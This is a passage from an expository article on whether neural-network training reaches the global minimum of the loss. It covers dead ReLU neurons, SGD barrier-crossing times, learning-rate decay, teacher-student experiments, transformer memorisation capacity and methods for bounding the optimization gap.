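| Size of network | Enough neurons to fit every example | Too few to fit the data exactly |
| Scale of starting weights | Chosen so that neurons barely move | Any common scale, with random biases |
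| Conclusion | Loss converges to F* | Loss stays above F* by an unspecified amount |

If a quarter of the neurons in a very wide network are inactive, the other three quarters can still fit every example, and the loss reaches zero. The inactive neurons matter only when every neuron is needed. Since n ReLU neurons can fit n distinct examples, F* can be positive only if there are more examples than neurons. The training set in the theorem of Do, Hannibal and Jentzen therefore has to grow with the network.

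The scale of the weights determines whether a wide network trains lazily, but it has no effect on which neurons are inactive, because multiplying w and b by the same positive constant does not change the sign of w·x + b.

A training run can miss the global minimum by a very small amount. For example, when fitting x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the best fit with k straight pieces has a mean squared error of 4/(45k⁴). A ReLU network with 100 neurons can make about 100 pieces, for an error of 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If a quarter of its neurons are inactive, about 75 pieces remain and the lowest reachable error is 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. This is about three times F*, so the run misses the global minimum, as the theorem states, but the difference is too small to notice when fitting a curve.

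Both papers stress that their results still allow training to reach a low loss without finding the global minimum. Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022) had already proved a result of this kind in *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, for networks with one input, one hidden layer of h neurons and an increasing target function. They showed that, with probability at least 1 − ch^(−κ), gradient flow brings the loss down to at most ch^(−κ), for some positive constants c and κ. So in wide networks, gradient flow is likely to avoid the bad local minima and end at a good one.

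The setting is very restricted. Only the biases are trained, and in the version for clipped neurons, whose output is limited to the range from 0 to 1, the starting weights are of order h^2.75 or more at width h (about 300,000 at width 100), so each neuron is almost a step function. The simulations are more relevant to practice. Ibragimov and colleagues also trained all the weights of networks with up to five layers, using SGD and, for some networks, Adam, and found the same pattern of good but not optimal end points.

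### Crossing a barrier by noise

Inactive neurons are stuck permanently, but a run in a poor valley can leave it if the gradients are noisy. On the two-valley function f, plain gradient descent that reaches w = 0.960 stays there. SGD with a constant step size keeps fluctuating, and a rare sequence of noisy steps in the same direction can carry it over the hump at w = 0.075.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) showed in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* that the expected number of steps SGD takes to get near a global minimum grows like exp(E/η), where η is the learning rate. Their upper and lower bounds on the exponent match for small η. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction and a single barrier of height B is in the way, E is 2B/σ².

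For f, the barrier is 1.011 − 0.294 = 0.717. With σ = 1 the estimate is exp(1.434/η):

| Step size η | Estimated steps to cross |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 million |
| 0.05 | 3 × 10¹² |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁶² |

The table is only a guide to orders of magnitude. The formula omits factors that grow more slowly than the exponential, and the theorem applies only to functions with bounded curvature, while the curvature of f is unbounded far from its valleys.

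With several valleys, the average time to reach the global minimum depends on the worst trap a run may fall into, even if a shorter route exists. Azizian and colleagues illustrate this with a two-variable function that has three minima in a row. Runs start in the middle valley, with the global minimum on one side and a trap deeper than the starting valley on the other. Some runs go straight to the global minimum, but those that fall into the trap first dominate the average. In 500 runs at each step size η, the logarithm of the average time rose almost linearly with 1/η, at close to the predicted slope.

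The exponent is zero if and only if every local minimum is global. The theorem can therefore turn facts about a loss surface into training times, and Azizian and colleagues propose using it this way for neural networks. But the theorem requires noise in every direction at every point. With n training examples, the sampling noise of SGD spans at most n − 1 directions, so the theorem does not apply to a network with at least as many weights as examples. The noise also disappears at weights that fit all the examples.

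### Shrinking the step size

The exponential crossing time grows with the number of weights, because a larger problem needs a smaller final step size. Near a minimum, SGD with step size η and unit noise in each of d directions leaves an excess loss of about ηd/4. With 100 weights, η must be about 0.004 to bring the loss within 0.1 of its minimum. If the loss is a sum of 100 copies of f, one for each weight, the estimated crossing time at that step size is around 10¹⁵⁵ steps. At η = 0.1, a weight crosses in a few million steps, but the noise leaves an excess loss of about 2.5.

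Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*, proved that starting with a large step size and shrinking it helps stochastic gradient descent (SGD) minimize functions they call block-separable. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, such a function of d variables is a sum of parts that each depend on a bounded number of variables. On some of these functions, SGD with a fixed step size of order ε/d takes a number of steps exponential in d to get within ε of the global minimum. If the step size instead falls linearly from a constant independent of d to about ε²/d, SGD gets that close with probability at least 2/3 in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε.

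The sum of copies of f shows why. At η = 0.1, SGD in the long run spends about exp(−2 × 0.60/0.1) of its time in the wrong valley, or less than one part in 100,000. After enough steps at that size, nearly all the weights are in the left valley, and since they cross independently, 100 weights take little longer than one. Shrinking the step then removes the jitter and keeps them there. The proof is difficult because the schedule is fixed in advance, so it must show that the weights will be in the right place when the step becomes too small for them to move. Each phase of the schedule ensures this by producing a good starting distribution for the next.

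Ozgul and colleagues also tested their schedules on three functions, the first of which is this sum. With a small fixed step size, the number of steps grew roughly exponentially with d on all three. With decay, the median over ten runs at d = 400 was about 8 million steps for the sum of copies of f, which took 42 seconds. The runs varied a lot, and at d = 100 the median was 3.2 million steps with a standard deviation of 6.7 million. Decay also did well on the third function, which the theorem does not cover because it adds a coupling between neighbouring weights.

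There are several reasons to be careful about applying this to neural networks:

- A network's loss is not block-separable, because all the weights affect the same predictions.
- The theorem assumes Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction and never fades. The noise of real batches is uneven and can vanish.
- The proof also needs SGD to mix about as fast as a continuous diffusion at each step size, which is an assumption about the function.
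- The slow alternative is a fixed step small enough to reach the final accuracy on its own.

No schedule can work in polynomial time on every function unless P = NP. Still, the theorem is the first proof of an exponential advantage for step-size decay. It concerns the global error, whereas earlier reasons for decay mostly concerned jitter around a minimum or performance on new data.

### Counting successes when the optimum is known

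Researchers can measure the global error directly by constructing a problem with a known solution. Safran and Shamir did this by training one network (the student) on targets produced by another (the teacher). The minimum loss, F*, is zero if the student is at least as wide as the teacher.

Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, trained students with one hidden layer by gradient flow and counted a run as successful only if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. A typical prediction is then off by about a billionth, so even a run that reaches a local minimum with low loss can count as a failure. The teacher networks had 2 to 16 hidden neurons and 2 to 16 inputs. Runs succeeded less often when the teacher had more neurons and more often when it had more inputs.

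The success rate also depended strongly on the teacher. Students did best when the teacher's neurons pointed in very different directions and half of the output weights were positive and half negative. They did worst when the neurons all pointed within a narrow cone and their output weights had the same sign. Randomly drawn teachers, which most theoretical work assumes, gave results in between. Sandbrink and colleagues cite earlier work in which most students failed to learn some teachers even at twice the teacher's width, so a few extra neurons do not always help.

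The failed runs were of two kinds. In some, every student neuron was still useful but the arrangement was wrong, for example because two student neurons had settled on the same teacher neuron. In others, training had moved the points where some neurons switch on or off outside the range of the data, leaving those neurons either dead or linear on the data. Jentzen's theorems instead concern neurons that are dead at the start of training.

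This second failure often began with an output weight of the wrong sign. In the single-neuron experiments, no student that started with the wrong sign matched its teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues therefore trained the output weights up to ten times faster and the hidden biases up to ten times slower, so that training could correct the sign before the neuron moved outside the range of the data. This raised success rates, whereas switching from gradient flow to Adam did not.

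In some cases, the global minimum can also be computed and compared with the result of training. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) shows that, for classification with a single input, the global minimum of the logarithmic loss with a penalty on large weights can be found by solving a convex problem. With a skip connection from input to output, training with Adam consistently reached or came close to this minimum. Without one, the best runs reached it, but the average and worst results typically stayed well above it. He and colleagues introduced skip connections to help very deep networks, but this network has only one hidden layer, so vanishing gradients across layers cannot explain the benefit.

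### Memorisation by transformers

Transformers are too complicated for any of these methods, but one can still ask whether training finds weights that memorise a given set of random facts. For example, the network might see the tokens for "Paris" and "capital of" and have to produce "France". Random facts share no pattern, so the network has to memorise each one.

Suitable weights are known to exist if the network is large enough. In *Exact Sequence Interpolation with Transformers*, Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua (2025) showed how to construct a transformer that exactly reproduces any given finite set of sequences, under mild conditions. The construction uses two blocks per output token and three more per sequence, so it takes 5,000 blocks for 1,000 sequences with one output token each. That is far deeper than any network people train, so the result doesn't establish what a practical network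 can do.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer that could be trained to memorise N facts perfectly. They used 11 values of N from 45 to 49,920, up to 40,000 full-batch steps per run, and a long automated search over training settings for each size. The smallest width that a one-layer network needed grew only logarithmically with N.

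Earlier experiments had found that the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues blame short training and too little tuning for this result. One of those studies trained for 50 to 200 passes, although its own analysis showed recall still improving up to about 1,000. In another, transformers stored about one bit per weight after seeing each fact 100 times and about two bits after 1,000 times. On those figures, speed error accounted for half of the network's apparent limit.

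The total number of weights does not grow logarithmically, because the table that stores a vector for each entity grows with the data. Each result is only an upper limit on the width a network needs, since a longer search could succeed with a narrower network. When Basareh and colleagues fixed the width at 8 and added layers, the number of memorised facts grew more slowly than the number of layers. The experiment cannot establish whether this reflects a limit on what deeper networks of this width can represent or a failure to train them within the budget.

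### Estimating the gap directly

For most networks, nobody can compute F* or design the problem so that its minimum is known. Exact solvers exist only for very small problems. *Deep-ICE* (2025) gives the first algorithm that finds the lowest possible number of misclassified training examples for a network with one hidden layer. Its running time is polynomial only if the number of inputs and neurons is fixed. It classified significantly more training examples correctly than ordinary training did, but part of that gap arises because ordinary training minimises a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes.

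Training several times and looking at the spread of the results takes less computation. *Bounding Global and Local Compression Error of Signal Parameterizations* (2026) applies this to networks that store signals such as medical scans, adding restarts until the estimate stops changing. According to the paper, this does not give a guaranteed upper bound, because all the runs may end in the same poor minimum. On the two-valley function, every gradient-descent run with small steps that starts between w = 0.08 and w = 1 ends at w = 0.960, so the spread is zero even though the loss is 0.60 above the global minimum.

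A training curve can flatten because the network has reached a global minimum, but also because of a poor valley, dead neurons or a badly chosen step size. In *Training Under Challenge*, Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) propose trying to beat the trained network with alternatives of the same architecture, made for instance by refitting the output layer, rebuilding some of the other layers or continuing the training. If the trained network has loss J and an alternative reaches loss B, then J is at least J − B above the global minimum loss F*. This bound requires no assumptions, and anyone can check it by evaluating the alternative.

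Failing to find a better network is evidence that training has come close to the global minimum only if the search would have revealed any large excess loss, meaning loss above that minimum. Suppose the alternatives tried are certain to include one that removes at least a fifth of any excess loss. If the best one removes only 0.01, the excess is at most 0.05. Similarly, under the PL condition, lack of progress implies a small excess loss. Yeganegi and colleagues derived guarantees of this kind for squared error and tested them on an 18-layer ResNet trained to imitate a network, so that the optimum was known. Eight kinds of alternative covered all 240 directions in which the outputs could be wrong, and the resulting bounds were between 1.74 and 3.02 times the true excess loss.

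That is quite tight, but a problem with 240 directions is small. A language model's outputs can be wrong in trillions of ways, and its loss is not squared error. The lower bound J − B would still work, as it does when one optimiser beats another on the same network and data.

No useful lower bound on F* is known for language models. Zero settles the question for a network that can memorise its data, but it is of little use here. Basareh and colleagues discuss an earlier estimate of about 3.6 bits of memorised data per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits, or about 0.01 bits per token for 3 trillion training tokens. Memorisation could therefore hardly lower the average loss, so F* depends almost entirely on how well the best network of that size could predict the text, which nobody knows.
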